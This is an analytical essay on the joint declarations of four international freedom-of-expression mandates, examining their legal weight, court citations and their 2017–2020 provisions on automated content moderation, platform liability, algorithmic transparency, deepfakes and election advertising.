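# The joint declarations of the UN, OSCE, OAS and African freedom-of-expression mandates on algorithms and AI

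## Who issues the joint declarations and what legal weight they have

A joint declaration on freedom of expression is a short statement by four experts on how human rights law applies to a current problem. Each expert holds a mandate from a different intergovernmental body, so lawyers call them mandate holders. The mandates belong to the United Nations (UN), to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, to the Organization of American States (OAS) and to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). *Joint declarations*, an online list kept by the OSCE Representative on Freedom of the Media, has 27 entries from November 1999 to October 2025. Early declarations covered subjects such as terrorism, broadcasting and defamation. Those of 2017, 2019, 2020, 2025 and 2026 also cover software that removes, ranks or produces what people see online.

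The joint declarations are soft law, meaning standards that are not legally binding but that courts, governments and companies may draw on. Their influence therefore depends on who supports them and on whether anyone with power uses them.

### The four mandates

The UN mandate is the oldest, created by the UN Commission on Human Rights in 1993 as the Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression. The Human Rights Council, which replaced the Commission in 2006, now appoints the rapporteur. The OSCE, a security organisation of 57 states in Europe, Central Asia and North America, created the post of Representative on Freedom of the Media in November 1997, and the states' foreign ministers appoint the representative. The African Commission, which monitors the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, created a special rapporteur in late 2004 and appoints one of its members to the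 post. The African rapporteur first joined a declaration in 2006, according to Freedex's *Joint Declarations on freedom of expression*, a page on a website of the UN Special Rapporteur.

The OAS Special Rapporteur for Freedom of Expression works inside the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, a body of seven independent experts that monitors human rights in the Americas. The Commission created the post in October 1997. GlobaLex's *Researching the Inter-American System of Human Rights* lists it beside other rapporteurships, including those on indigenous peoples, women and migrants. The Special Rapporteur runs a permanent office and reports to the Commission every year. The Special Rapporteur does not decide cases, but the Commission receives complaints from individuals and can send cases to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the states that accept its jurisdiction.

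### How a declaration was made

The first declaration followed a meeting that ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, held in London in November 1999. The legal scholar Sejal Parmar recounts in *The significance of the joint declarations on freedom of expression* (2019) that Abid Hussain for the UN, Freimut Duve for the OSCE and Santiago Canton for the OAS agreed on a broad statement. This developed into a routine in which the mandate holders chose the subject, and ARTICLE 19 convened them, set the timetable and produced drafts. The Centre for Law and Democracy, a Canadian organisation, joined ARTICLE 19 in this work in 2010. The mandate holders discussed the drafts, adopted the final text and bore responsibility for it.

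Preparing a declaration could take most of a year. According to the preamble of the OSCE's *Declaración conjunta sobre delitos contra la libertad de expresión* (2012), the mandate holders met in Paris in September 2011 and in Tunis in May 2012 to work on the declaration on crimes against freedom of expression. They adopted it that June. They often launched a declaration on World Press Freedom Day, 3 May. Parmar notes in *The Joint Declarations on Freedom of Expression* (2022), a working paper for the OSCE Representative, that the preambles of 2021 and 2022 still credit both organisations. The process changed for the 2025 declaration.

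### The law underneath

The main binding rule behind the declarations is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966 that most states have ratified. (The organisation ARTICLE 19 takes its name from the article with the same number in the older Universal Declaration of Human Rights.)

Under the article's first paragraph, everyone may hold opinions without interference. Here the Covenant allows no restriction at all: a state may not punish a belief or force anyone to give it up. Under the second paragraph, everyone may seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, in any medium and across borders, so the right belongs to readers as much as to writers. The third paragraph permits restrictions on expression, but only those that pass what lawyers call the three-part test:

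1. The restriction must have a basis in law, in terms clear enough for people to foresee what they risk.
2. It must serve an aim on a closed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
3. It must be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it. If a milder measure would do, the state has to use the milder measure.

A restriction that fails any step violates the right. A ban on "harmful rumours" would probably fail the first step, however good its purpose, because nobody could tell in advance what it covered.

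Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights sets a similar test, with a longer list of aims. In *Case of Delfi AS v. Estonia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights restated that a restriction must be "prescribed by law", pursue a legitimate aim and be "necessary in a democratic society". To be "necessary", a restriction must meet a "pressing social need", and the Court leaves national authorities some latitude in judging that need.

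All of this binds states. A company is not a party to the Covenant, so a platform that deletes a post under its own rules cannot breach it. A state may breach it by ordering an unjustified deletion or by failing to protect people against private abuses. The starting point for companies' own conduct is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, a company should avoid infringing people's rights and carry out human rights due diligence, which means finding out what harm its business does or could do, acting on the findings, checking whether the action works, and accounting for it publicly. It should also help to put right the harm it has caused. The Principles created no new legal obligations, so a joint declaration's demands on companies are soft law based on other soft law, while its demands on states can often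 rest on a treaty.

### The case for the declarations and the case against

Parmar, who found that scholars had paid the declarations little attention, argues both for and against giving them weight. Her first argument in their favour is that they combine the authority of four posts. All four posts ultimately rest on the will of states, even where a regional commission created them, and a text that all four holders agree on should be more persuasive than the view of any one of them.

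She also argues that the mandate holders can respond faster than courts or the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant. A court has to wait for a case, and the Committee had issued only two general comments on Article 19 by the time she wrote, one in 1983 and one in 2011. The mandate holders warned about new counter-terrorism laws less than three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

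Parmar also credits the joint declarations with recognising a right before the courts did. The 2004 declaration recognised a right of access to information held by public bodies, which the Inter-American Court recognised in 2006, the European Court in 2009 and the Human Rights Committee in 2011. The dates are correct, but they don't show that the declaration influenced these bodies. Of the 118 states that had access-to-information laws or policies when Parmar wrote, 62 had adopted them by the end of 2004, so the movement was already well under way. Parmar claims only that the text "contributed to the normative backdrop".

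Other bodies do not always adopt the positions that the mandate holders take first. In 2002 the mandate holders called for the abolition of all criminal defamation laws. In 2011 the Human Rights Committee asked states only to consider decriminalisation, and the European Court does not treat every criminal penalty for defamation as disproportionate. Parmar reports that around 160 countries still had criminal defamation laws by 2022.

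A declaration lacks the force of a treaty and the standing of a general comment, which is an authoritative interpretation of a treaty. Parmar argues that where the mandate holders go beyond what courts have accepted, they may leave people confused about what states have actually promised. She also describes the two organisations' hold on the drafting as a "monopoly" and suggests bringing in others with relevant expertise, such as the digital rights group Access Now or the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. She adds that the press hardly notices the declarations. For the 2017 one, she could point to only one short article, in the *Philippine Star*.

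The criticism of how the declarations are drafted extends to their use in court. ARTICLE 19 also intervenes in court cases, and Parmar lists several in which it relied on joint declarations. An organisation that drafts a standard and then presents it to judges as an international standard is to some extent citing itself, though adoption by the mandate holders partly answers that objection. Judges who cite a declaration may also have learned of it from an intervener rather than through their own research.

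### Quoting a declaration without following it

*Delfi* shows that a quotation can carry little weight. Delfi ran one of Estonia's largest news portals, where a balanced article about a ferry company drew 185 reader comments. The Estonian courts found about twenty of them defamatory, and most of those amounted to hate speech or incitement to violence against a man identified in the judgment as L. Delfi removed the defamatory comments as soon as L.'s lawyers complained, about six weeks after they were posted. The courts still held the company liable and awarded L. the equivalent of 320 euros.

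In the Delfi case, the Grand Chamber, the largest formation of the European Court of Human Rights, quoted the joint declaration of December 2005 among its international materials. The mandate holders had opposed holding people liable for online content "of which they are not the author", except where those people had adopted it as their own or disobeyed a court order to remove it. The 2017 declaration has its own version of this rule. Delfi had removed the comments without a court order, so under the 2005 rule it should have won, unless inviting comments for profit counts as adopting them. The Court found no violation, by fifteen votes to two, and did not mention the declaration again in its 53 paragraphs of reasoning. A comment on the media-law blog Inforrm (2015) reported that ARTICLE 19, which had intervened in the case, was "deeply disappointed".

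The judgment also matters for automated moderation. Delfi had a filter that deleted comments containing the stems of certain vulgar words, but it missed open threats, and the Court gave that failure as one of its reasons for upholding liability. Four judges who agreed with the result warned that a duty to prevent unlawful comments from appearing would in practice force a portal to check every comment beforehand, by machine or by hand. A liability rule can therefore lead a company to automate more of its moderation, even if the rule doesn't mention software.

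Three years later the same sentence appeared in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Magyar Jeti Zrt v. Hungary* (2018), which had the opposite outcome. The Hungarian news site 444.hu had reported that football supporters threatened mostly Roma pupils at a village school. Its article linked to a YouTube interview in which a local Roma leader blamed the political party Jobbik. The Hungarian courts treated the link as spreading a defamatory falsehood, regardless of the journalist's good faith. The European Court's seven judges unanimously found a violation of Article 10.

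Parmar counts this among the "positive rulings", those whose outcome follows the declaration that the Court cited. The outcome does fit, but the Court never refers to the declaration in its reasoning, and its own test is looser. The judges asked whether the journalist had endorsed the linked statement, repeated it or merely linked to it, whether he knew or could reasonably have known that it was unlawful, and whether he had acted in good faith. Under that test, a publisher might be liable for a link without having defied a court order. Only Judge Pinto de Albuquerque, in a separate opinion, used the declaration in his reasoning. He wrote that a journalist who simply posts a link should be liable only for ignoring a binding court decision, and his footnotes cite the paragraph that quotes the 2005 text. Parmar also notes that he gave the declarations more weight than his colleagues did.

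Other cases citing the declarations had equally mixed outcomes. In *Stoll v Switzerland* (2007), the European Court quoted the 2006 declaration's passage on journalists who publish confidential information, but upheld a journalist's conviction for doing so. In *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v Hungary* (2016), it cited the 2004 declaration and found a violation because the authorities had refused information to a non-governmental organisation. A South African High Court referred to the 2002 declaration's call to abolish criminal defamation, but held that the crime was constitutional as applied to the media.

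Russian courts have relied on the 2011 declaration on the internet, but have also denied that it binds them. The Supreme Court of the Chuvash Republic, a region on the Volga, relied on it in June 2012 when it overturned a decision against the owner of an internet portal. Parmar also cites rulings, including two from the same court in June and July 2012, which stressed that the declaration was "not a norm of law" that judges had to apply. One ruling of each kind has the same date, so the two may concern the same dispute. The positions are compatible in any case, because a judge can find a text persuasive and still deny that it is binding. In eight other Russian cases, courts referred to the declaration's paragraph protecting companies that merely transmit content, but not to uphold freedom of expression.

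Neither the Inter-American Court nor the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights appeared to have explicitly cited a joint declaration by early 2019, when Parmar's survey ended.

### Mention, reliance and reuse

A count of citations is too coarse a measure for these cases. A *mention* is an appearance in a list of materials, a footnote or a summary of someone's argument. *Reliance* means that the decision-maker gives the declaration as a reason, so the argument would be missing a step without it. *Reuse* means that another text uses the declaration's wording, with or without naming it. The majority's quotations in *Delfi* and *Magyar Jeti* are mentions, while Pinto de Albuquerque's opinion is an example of reliance.

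*Delfi* also contains a likely case of reuse. Just before the 2005 sentence, the Court quoted a 2011 report by the UN Special Rapporteur that repeats the phrase about content "of which they are not the author" almost word for word. The quoted passage omits the two exceptions. Because a holder of the same UN mandate had helped to adopt the 2005 text, reuse by a legislature or a company would be stronger evidence of influence, though even then someone would have to rule out a common source.

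### An invented case

A hypothetical case will help compare the later declarations. A week before a national election, a journalist correctly reports on a large social network that two polling stations have moved. The platform's software classes the post as false election information and removes it before anyone has looked at it. On the same network, few people see a small party's posts because the ranking software predicts they will attract little attention and places them low in users' feeds. No official has asked for either result.

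The three-part test does not bind the platform directly, though it would apply to a law that required such removals. The Guiding Principles do cover the company's conduct, but only in general terms that apply to any business. The 2005 rule on liability would protect the platform from a lawsuit over the journalist's words, but it gives the journalist no way to get the post restored and does not address the small party's ranking.

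## The 2017 declaration on disinformation and automated content removal

The four mandate holders adopted the *Joint Declaration on Freedom of Expression and "Fake News", Disinformation and Propaganda* in Vienna on 3 March 2017. Parmar cites a Collins Dictionary finding that use of the phrase "fake news" rose by 365 per cent between 2016 and November 2017. David Kaye, then the UN rapporteur, warned in *Freedom of Expression Monitors Issue Joint Declaration on 'Fake News'* (2017) that efforts to counter fake news "could lead to censorship". In the preamble, the mandate holders also objected to public authorities who called the media "the opposition" or accused it of "lying". They therefore wrote separate rules for governments that punish falsehood and governments that spread it.

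### Two rules on falsehood

Under paragraph 2a, general legal bans on spreading information "based on vague and ambiguous ideas", such as "false news" or "non-objective information", fail the three-part test, and states should abolish them. The preamble adds the broader objection that the right to impart information is not limited to "correct" statements.

States may still act against some falsehoods. Paragraph 2b allows civil defamation suits, provided that defendants can escape liability by proving that their statements were true and can use other defences, such as fair comment. In the Centre for Law and Democracy's *2017 Joint Declaration by Special Rapporteurs on “Fake News”* (2017), Toby Mendel, who directed one of the two organisations that helped with the drafting, objected only to "blanket rules" against false statements. A narrow law against deliberately sending voters to the wrong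 polling station is a harder case. It is not obviously a "general" ban, and a legislature could word it clearly, but it would still have to pass the three-part test like any other restriction. The mandate holders did not say whether it would.

Under paragraph 2c, state actors should not make, sponsor, encourage or pass on statements that they "know or reasonably should know to be false" or that show "a reckless disregard for verifiable information". The declaration defines the first kind as disinformation and the second as propaganda. The standard for officials is stricter than the one for private citizens. A citizen who repeats a false claim about a vaccine does not lose the protection of Article 19 merely by being wrong, but a health minister who repeats it after the ministry's own scientists have disproved it breaks the rule, even if the minister sincerely believes it.

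The double standard makes sense, because freedom of expression protects people against the state and was not meant to protect official lies. But paragraph 2(c) has no means of enforcement. The declaration names no body to decide what a minister should have known and sets no consequence for a breach, and governments prone to lying are the least likely to accept either voluntarily.

### What companies owe people whose posts they remove

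The declaration's clearest statement about software is in its preamble. The mandate holders were concerned about measures that intermediaries take "through automated processes, such as algorithms or digital recognition-based content removal systems". (A recognition system can, for example, compare an upload with a database of known images.) They said that some of these measures are opaque, deny people minimum due process or restrict content unduly. A preamble creates no duties, so any duties to address these problems would have to come from the numbered paragraphs.

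Paragraph 1g rules out, without exception, filters that a government imposes and users do not control. Paragraph 1f still allows a state to block a whole website in extreme cases, if the blocking is lawful, necessary and proportionate. A filter that a parent switches on at home is acceptable because the user controls it, and paragraph 4e calls on companies to support research on tools against disinformation that people can choose to use.

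The weak point of 1g is the word "imposed", because the declaration does not say how much pressure on a platform amounts to imposing a filter. For example, a law that fines platforms for every unlawful post left up for more than an hour does not order anyone to install a filter, yet a large platform could hardly comply without one. The mandate holders knew of the problem, since in the preamble they deplore attempts to "privatise" control by putting pressure on intermediaries. Paragraph 1g does not cover filters that platforms adopt for their own reasons.

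Paragraphs 4a to 4c deal with companies that restrict users' posts beyond what the law requires. Under 4a, a company should set clear policies in advance, base them on "objectively justifiable criteria rather than ideological or political goals", and consult its users where possible. Under 4b, users should be able to find and understand those policies, including detailed information about how the company enforces them. Under 4c, the company should promptly notify users whose content may face action and let them contest it, subject only to legal or reasonable practical constraints. It should also examine claims carefully before it acts and treat similar cases the same way.

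Paragraphs 4b and 4c apply only to restrictions that go "beyond legal requirements", because both refer back to 4a. If a statute obliges a platform to delete a user's post, these paragraphs do not entitle the user to notice or an appeal. The user would have to challenge the statute itself under the three-part test.

Paragraph 4(d) extends "the standards outlined in paragraph 4(b)" to automated processes, "subject only to legitimate competitive or operational needs". A company should therefore explain its software as it explains its policies, though it may withhold some information. Paragraph 4(d) does not mention 4(c), so, read strictly, the declaration would give a person notice and a chance to object if a moderator deletes their post, but only an explanation of the system if a program deletes it.

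That result is hard to reconcile with the concern about due process in the preamble. A better reading is that 4c already applies to automated removal, because it covers "actions covered by paragraph 4(a)", and these include deletions whether a person or a program carries them out. Paragraph 4d would then extend the duty to explain to matters that 4a does not reach, such as ranking. This reading makes more sense of the whole text, although it is strange that 4d allows exceptions for automated deletions if 4b already required companies to explain them without exception. A company that wanted to avoid hearing appeals against its software could still point to the wording of 4d. A reference to 4c in that paragraph would have prevented this.

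Some exception is reasonable, because a spammer who knows which features trigger a filter can write around them, and a competitor could copy a published ranking formula. The word "legitimate" implies that a company needs a real reason. But the declaration leaves the company to judge its own reasons, and the workings of a ranking system are what it is most likely to call a trade secret.

### Who is liable for a post that software recommends

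Paragraph 1d sets out the liability rule, which the mandate holders repeated in 2020. Intermediaries "should never be liable" for content made by others unless they "specifically intervene" in it or refuse to obey a removal order that they have the technical capacity to carry out. The order must come from an independent and impartial body, such as a court, after a fair procedure, so a complaint from the person defamed or a demand from a minister is not enough.

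The 2005 rule made an exception for people who had "adopted" the content as their own. The phrase about specific intervention appeared in 2011, in a paragraph that Parmar quotes. That paragraph covered only those who "simply" provide technical services, such as access, search, transmission and caching. In 2017 the mandate holders kept the phrase but applied it to intermediaries in general. The test was easy to apply to access providers, which rarely do anything to an individual message, but it is difficult to apply to social networks, whose software determines who will see each post and how prominently.

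The 2011 text provides the best argument that ranking is not a specific intervention. It listed search among the protected services, and a search engine cannot work without ranking its results, so the mandate holders must have thought that a company could rank content without specifically intervening in it. The word "specifically" also suggests a decision about a particular post, whereas a ranking formula applies to all posts. If ranking did count, a network that ranks everything would have no immunity.

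On the other side, a recommender system goes beyond ranking search results by choosing posts for particular people, who often never asked for anything of the kind, and the company earns money from their attention. The harm from a defamatory post depends heavily on how many people see it, so a company that promotes the post contributes more to the harm than one that only hosts it.

The text favours the platforms on ordinary ranking, because a formula that predicts what each user will click on is not a specific intervention, however large its effects. An employee's decision to pick out one post and promote it to millions is a specific intervention on any sensible reading. The declaration does not settle the many cases in between, such as a company setting its software to boost every post about one candidate. A court could avoid the question by separating the post from the recommendation, since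 paragraph 1d concerns liability for "third party content" and a claim that a company designed its recommender carelessly would be about the company's own conduct. The declaration neither adopts that distinction nor rules it out.

A larger dispute is whether companies should have such broad immunity at all. Much of the argument came up in an Indian case. In 2023 the central government amended its internet rules to require platforms to make reasonable efforts not to host information about the government's business that an official fact-check unit had identified as "fake, false or misleading". A platform that kept such a post up risked losing its statutory immunity for what users write. The comedian Kunal Kamra and two media associations challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court.

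Tushar Mehta, for the government, argued that the rule forced nobody to delete anything. A platform that disagreed with the unit would lose its immunity, but it could still defend the post in court, which would make the final decision. Patel (2024), in *Kunal Kamra vs Union Of India*, rejected this. He agreed with Kamra's counsel that a platform will remove one user's post rather than risk its whole business. He also quoted a US appeals court, which had reasoned in *Zeran v America Online* that companies liable once notified of a post would remove whatever drew a complaint, and would have a reason to stop checking posts themselves, since checking would give them the knowledge that makes them liable.

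The second judge, Neela Gokhale, upheld the rule. According to the summary in the Bombay High Court's *Kunal Kamra versus Union of India* (2024), she held that a platform could meet its duty with a disclaimer and that the complaints procedure was a sufficient safeguard. A third judge broke the tie against the government on 20 September 2024 (Rajput, 2024, *Unravelling the Bombay High Court's Ruling on Freedom of Speech and Expression*). Patel relied on the Indian Constitution and thought it unnecessary to survey other countries' law, so his opinion supports the reasoning behind 1d but is not evidence of the declaration's influence.

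The reasoning in *Zeran* also exposes a tension within the declaration. Under paragraph 4c, companies should examine claims carefully. If reviewing a post and deciding to leave it up counted as a specific intervention, a company that followed 4c would lose its immunity under 1d. The two paragraphs are consistent only if "intervene" means more than reviewing a post.

The case against the immunity is that it leaves the victim of a defamatory post in a weak position. The post's author may be anonymous or penniless, and under 1d the platform can ignore the victim's complaints until a court or similar body has made an order. The mandate holders restated this position less than two years after the European Court had upheld a portal's liability in *Delfi*, where nobody had obtained a court order. A European news site in 2017 therefore could not assume that it would "never" be liable for comments.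 1d is the part of the declaration furthest from what courts had accepted. The mandate holders could have taken a middle course by requiring a platform to respond to a detailed complaint without making it liable every time it judged the complaint wrongly.

### The polling-station post

The journalist in the invented case is better off under the 2017 text than under the 2005 rule. The platform should have published its policy on false election information in advance and explained how it enforces it. On the broader reading of 4c, it should also notify the journalist promptly and allow a challenge. Deleting an accurate post that no person has reviewed is hard to reconcile with the duty to examine claims carefully, though that phrase fits complaints from other users better than a program's prediction.

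The journalist's main problem is time, because the vote is a week away and paragraph 4c sets no deadline for deciding a challenge. The platform could restore the post the day after the election and still claim to have complied. Paragraph 4c also does not require a human to decide the challenge. Paragraph 1g does not apply because no official asked for the removal, but it would if the election authority had ordered the platform to run the software.

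The small party gets much less protection. Paragraph 4a covers companies that "intend to take action to restrict" content, but the platform does not intend to restrict the party's posts. Its software has only predicted that few people will be interested in them. Under 4d, the platform should explain how its ranking works, unless it can claim a competitive need for secrecy. The party might then learn why its posts rank low, but it would have no right to challenge the result. Under 4e, companies should check that their advertising models do not harm the diversity of opinions, but the party's complaint is about unpaid posts.

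Suppose instead that the post had been false and that the ranking software had shown it to 100,000 voters. Under the reading of paragraph 1d that best fits the text, the platform would not be liable unless it disobeyed a removal order, and a court might not issue one before the polls opened. Paragraph 2d, which says State actors should take care that the information they put out on matters of public interest is reliable, is more practical here. An election authority that quickly published the correct addresses would help voters more than a lawsuit would.

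### Who has used the text

The highest praise came from an independent expert group on fake news that the European Commission had set up. Its March 2018 report called the declaration the "most focused, recent treatment" of how human rights standards apply to disinformation. Parmar attributes these words to the Commission itself, but her footnote cites the group's report. She does not identify any recommendation that the group took from the declaration.

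Parmar also points out that a House of Commons committee received the text as written evidence for its inquiry into fake news. Whoever submitted the text was using it, but Parmar gives no example of the committee's members drawing on it, which they would have to do for the committee to have used it too.

Kaye cited the declaration on Twitter in December 2017, when he commented on making false information a crime, and again on 2 April 2018, when he commented on Malaysia's new legislation against fake news. Paragraph 2a is directly relevant to such laws. But Kaye had helped to adopt the declaration, so his tweets show only that he still supported it. In her 2022 paper, Parmar adds that his successor, Irene Khan, "built on" the text by devoting her 2021 report to disinformation. Disinformation was widely discussed at the time, so Khan's choice of subject is weak evidence that the declaration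 influenced her.

Media Defence, an organisation that supports journalists in court, offers a training course on digital rights that includes the page *What is ‘False News’?*. The page quotes paragraphs 2a to 2d of the declaration in full but leaves out the paragraphs on intermediaries. Lawyers who take the course may later cite the quoted paragraphs in court.

On 6 March 2026, Kenya's Court of Appeal struck down two sections of a 2018 cybercrime law that had made it a crime to publish false information. The judges compared the sections to "unguided missiles", according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Kenya court strikes down ‘fake news’ sections of cyber law* (2026). The ruling does almost exactly what paragraph 2a of the declaration calls for, but it would be premature to credit the declaration for it.

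The Bloggers Association of Kenya, which brought the case, has published a summary of the court's reasons. According to the summary, the court found that the sections were too unclear and violated the Kenyan constitution's guarantees of free expression and a free media. They could apply to people who forwarded a message without knowing it was false. The court also reasoned that claims considered false may later prove true, as Galileo's theories did, and that Kenya already had other laws against the worst harms. The summary does not mention a joint declaration. The association may have left out some authorities the court cited, but the constitution alone could support the result.

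The declaration could have influenced the judgment, because ARTICLE 19 helped to draft it and ARTICLE 19 East Africa is a party to the litigation. Showing that it did would require finding the declaration in the organisation's arguments and then tracing it into the judges' reasoning. The outcome may also change on appeal. The public prosecutor has filed an appeal, and on 17 July 2026 the Supreme Court of Kenya, in *The Speaker, National Assembly versus The Bloggers Association of Kenya (BAKE)* (2026), gave the Speaker seven days to file a notice of appeal as well.

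None of these uses, as Parmar and Media Defence describe them, relied on the clauses about algorithms. Those clauses attracted little notice even on the day of the launch, when the Centre for Law and Democracy's press release listed the declaration's demands on companies but did not mention software. The closest possible examples are two academic articles from 2020 on Parmar's list of works that refer to the joint declarations. Emma Llansó wrote about why AI will not solve the problems of filtering, and Alan Sears wrote about algorithmic speech. Parmar does not specify which declarations either article cites.

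## The 2019 and 2020 declarations on company power, AI data and election content

In 2017 the mandate holders worried mostly about governments, including those that put pressure on platforms, but in 2019 they treated the platforms' own power as a danger. All four adopted the *Twentieth Anniversary Joint Declaration* in London on 10 July 2019, and the OSCE (2019) announced it the same day from a media-freedom conference that Britain and Canada organised. Section 3 of the declaration is titled "Private Control as a Threat to Freedom of Expression".

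The mandate holders saw the threat as "unaccountable private domination" of communications by a few companies, chiefly social networks and search platforms. A government that wants to silence a newspaper has to satisfy the three-part test, and a court can check whether it has, but a dominant platform can change its rules overnight and silence far more people without justifying itself to anyone outside the company. In the preamble, the mandate holders also linked threats to independent media to falling advertising revenue, and in paragraph 1e they asked states to reduce the harm that dominant online advertising companies do to journalism.

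Paragraph 3a calls for independent oversight of company content rules that may conflict with human rights. The nearest existing example is Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts. According to the Board's *Australian Electoral Commission Voting Rules* (2024), Meta must follow its decisions about individual posts but only has to respond to its recommendations. Khan (2025), in *Freedom of expression and elections in the digital age*, notes that Meta rejected the Board's advice to suspend the account of Cambodia's prime minister, who kept threatening his opponents. The Board provides only part of the oversight that 3a describes, because Meta can reject its advice on the hardest questions.

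Under paragraph 3c, companies would publish continuing assessments of their effects on human rights. The UN Guiding Principles already point toward such assessments, but 3c backs them with state regulation or oversight. Paragraph 3f deals with concentrated ownership and abuse of a dominant market position. Competition matters for speech because users who dislike a platform's rules can leave only if they have an alternative.

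Paragraph 3b, on "advertising-dependent business models", is the riskiest of these remedies. A company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, so it has a reason to spread whatever holds their attention, true or not. The mandate holders wanted regulation to deal with the resulting spread of "deception, disinformation and hateful expression". But much of that expression is lawful, and a government could use a law on business models to make platforms bury whatever its ministers call deception. Limiting the personal data that advertisers may use would avoid this problem, because the limit would apply whatever an advertisement's content. Khan's version is safer than 3b because it recommends that regulation encourage due diligence and transparency rather than try to control content.

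Section 3 also has no clear addressee. The declaration directs section 1 at states and section 2 at "States and other actors", but in section 3 it only urges "the development of" the remedies, so it is hard to say who is responsible if nobody develops them.

### What an auditor could learn from the data

Paragraph 3d calls for legal and technological solutions that allow "transparent algorithmic curation and moderation of content". It also calls for "full disclosure and audit-ability of the data that informs Artificial Intelligence". That data certainly includes training data, the examples from which software learns, such as posts that moderators have marked as false or acceptable. It probably also includes information the software uses when it runs, such as a record of what each user has clicked.

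An auditor could learn a good deal from the training data about the filter that deleted the journalist's post in the invented case. The auditor could count the examples in each language and check the moderators' labels against the facts. Moderators might have marked almost every post about a moved polling station as false because almost all such posts at earlier elections had been false. That would largely explain the mistake.

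The training data would not explain everything. Suppose the filter scores each post from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be false election information, and the journalist's post scores 0.8. A platform that deletes everything above 0.7 would remove it, while one that deletes only posts above 0.95 and sends those between 0.7 and 0.95 to a moderator might well keep it up. Both platforms could have used identical training data. Ranking has the same problem, since a company can use the same record of clicks to train software to predict what people will click next or which posts will keep them on the site longest. The auditor would have to know which goal the company had set.

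Some automated moderation needs no training data. Before Australia's 2023 referendum on an Indigenous advisory body, Meta searched for posts that might encourage illegal voting. The Oversight Board found that Meta's keyword system flagged two posts for the phrases "double vote" and "vote multiple times", and human reviewers then removed them. It is unclear whether a keyword list counts as data that "informs" AI. The first part of 3d would cover the system, but "transparent" is a much looser requirement than "full disclosure".

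There are good reasons not to publish everything. Training data can contain deleted posts and people's reading habits, and removing names may not anonymize a post whose wording identifies its author. The 2019 declaration itself calls for privacy by design in paragraph 2f. Competitors and spammers could exploit published data as easily as a published formula, yet paragraph 3d lacks the exception the 2017 declaration made for such risks.

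The most workable reading of paragraph 3d is that companies should give full disclosure to auditors, under a duty of confidentiality, and not to the public. The wording gives this reading some support, because paragraph 3c says that companies should disclose impact assessments "to the public" and 3d omits those words. Even so, 3d should specify who would receive the "full disclosure" it demands.

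According to Khan, companies have since become less open with their data. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to study political activity on its platforms, and replaced it with a more restrictive one. X made its data too expensive for many researchers. Google, X and Meta reportedly resisted requests from South Africa's Electoral Commission for data on how they assessed risks and applied their election policies.

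David Kaye, who joined the 2019 declaration as UN rapporteur, had issued a report on AI in August 2018 that may be a source for 3d. Parmar lists that report among those that refer to the joint declarations, so earlier declarations may also have influenced it. A close match in wording between the report and 3d would mainly show that Kaye had used his own work in the drafting.

### Deepfakes

Paragraph 3e covers disinformation, including "deep fakes", which are realistic but fabricated recordings of real people. Under this paragraph, responses to disinformation should be targeted and publicly accountable, and should meet the three-part test. Because 3e is in the section on private power, it is best read as a standard for companies' own rules too.

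By that standard, Meta's rule on manipulated media was poor. The Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) concerned a seven-second clip that looped real footage to make Joe Biden appear to touch his adult granddaughter inappropriately. Meta's rule applied only to videos made or altered with AI that showed people saying words they had not said. The Board agreed that the clip did not break the rule, but it found the rule incoherent. It recommended that Meta cover every method of alteration and label misleading media instead of removing them, unless they broke another rule.

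In *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* (2025), the Oversight Board required a label on a recording in which two politicians seemed to discuss rigging an election less than two weeks away. The recording was probably manipulated, and Meta had left it unlabelled. A label restricts speech less than a deletion does, so the Board was applying the third step of the test. Paragraph 3e avoids Meta's mistake because it treats deepfakes as one form of disinformation rather than making everything depend on the technology.

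### Elections, targeted advertising and "computational propaganda"

Only the UN, OSCE and OAS mandate holders adopted the *Joint Declaration on Freedom of Expression and Elections in the Digital Age* on 30 April 2020. If a declaration's authority comes from the agreement of all four mandates, as Parmar argues, this one had less authority when it was adopted. The African mandate holder has since helped make up for this by joining the other three in reaffirming the 2020 text in the preamble to their 2026 declaration on children, the *Joint Declaration on the Right to Freedom of Expression*.

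The 2020 declaration settles a question that the 2017 declaration left open by saying, in paragraph 1c ii, that states should pass clear and proportionate laws against statements "specifically designed to obstruct individuals' right to vote", such as deliberate lies about where or when to vote. Someone who misreads an official notice and passes on the wrong address would not break such a law. In the preceding paragraph, the mandate holders ask states to avoid "criminalising disinformation". The two provisions are consistent if the penalty is civil, or if lies about voting procedure are treated as a separate category, but the mandate holders did not choose between these explanations.

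The 2020 declaration repeated the liability rule less carefully. Under the 2017 declaration, a platform had to obey a removal order only if it came from an independent and impartial body. Paragraph 1c iv of the 2020 text refers just to "a legally binding order". Where a minister's order has the force of law, a platform that defied it could lose its protection from liability during an election campaign. The mandate holders probably did not mean to weaken the rule, since they reaffirmed the 2017 declaration in the preamble.

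The preamble defines "computational propaganda" as "employing automated tools to influence behaviour". One example would be using software to run thousands of fake accounts that make a rumour look popular. The surrounding text limits the term to misuse that aims "to subvert election processes"; the definition alone would also cover an automatic text message reminding people to vote. None of the numbered paragraphs uses the term, although in paragraph 2a iv the mandate holders ask platforms to make a reasonable effort against disinformation and "election related spam".

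Paragraph 1b vi is stricter. States should not allow political advertising that uses personal data to target individuals unless they have consented to its use "for this purpose". Accepting a platform's general terms would hardly be enough. It is unclear whether the rule covers social networks, because the paragraph refers to advertising "through the media", and elsewhere the mandate holders distinguish digital media from online intermediaries. The Centre for Law and Democracy's *2020 Joint Declaration on Freedom of Expression and Elections* (2020) summarises the rule without that limit, which suggests that the drafters meant to include them.

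The argument for requiring consent is that targeting lets a party tell different voters different things, with little chance that opponents will notice and reply. But targeting is also cheap, and a new party with little money may have no other way to find its likely supporters. A consent rule could therefore help established parties, which can afford to advertise to everybody. The mandate holders were aware that targeting can benefit smaller parties, since the preamble welcomes technology that helps parties "with limited resources".

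### Ranking and the disclosure of effects

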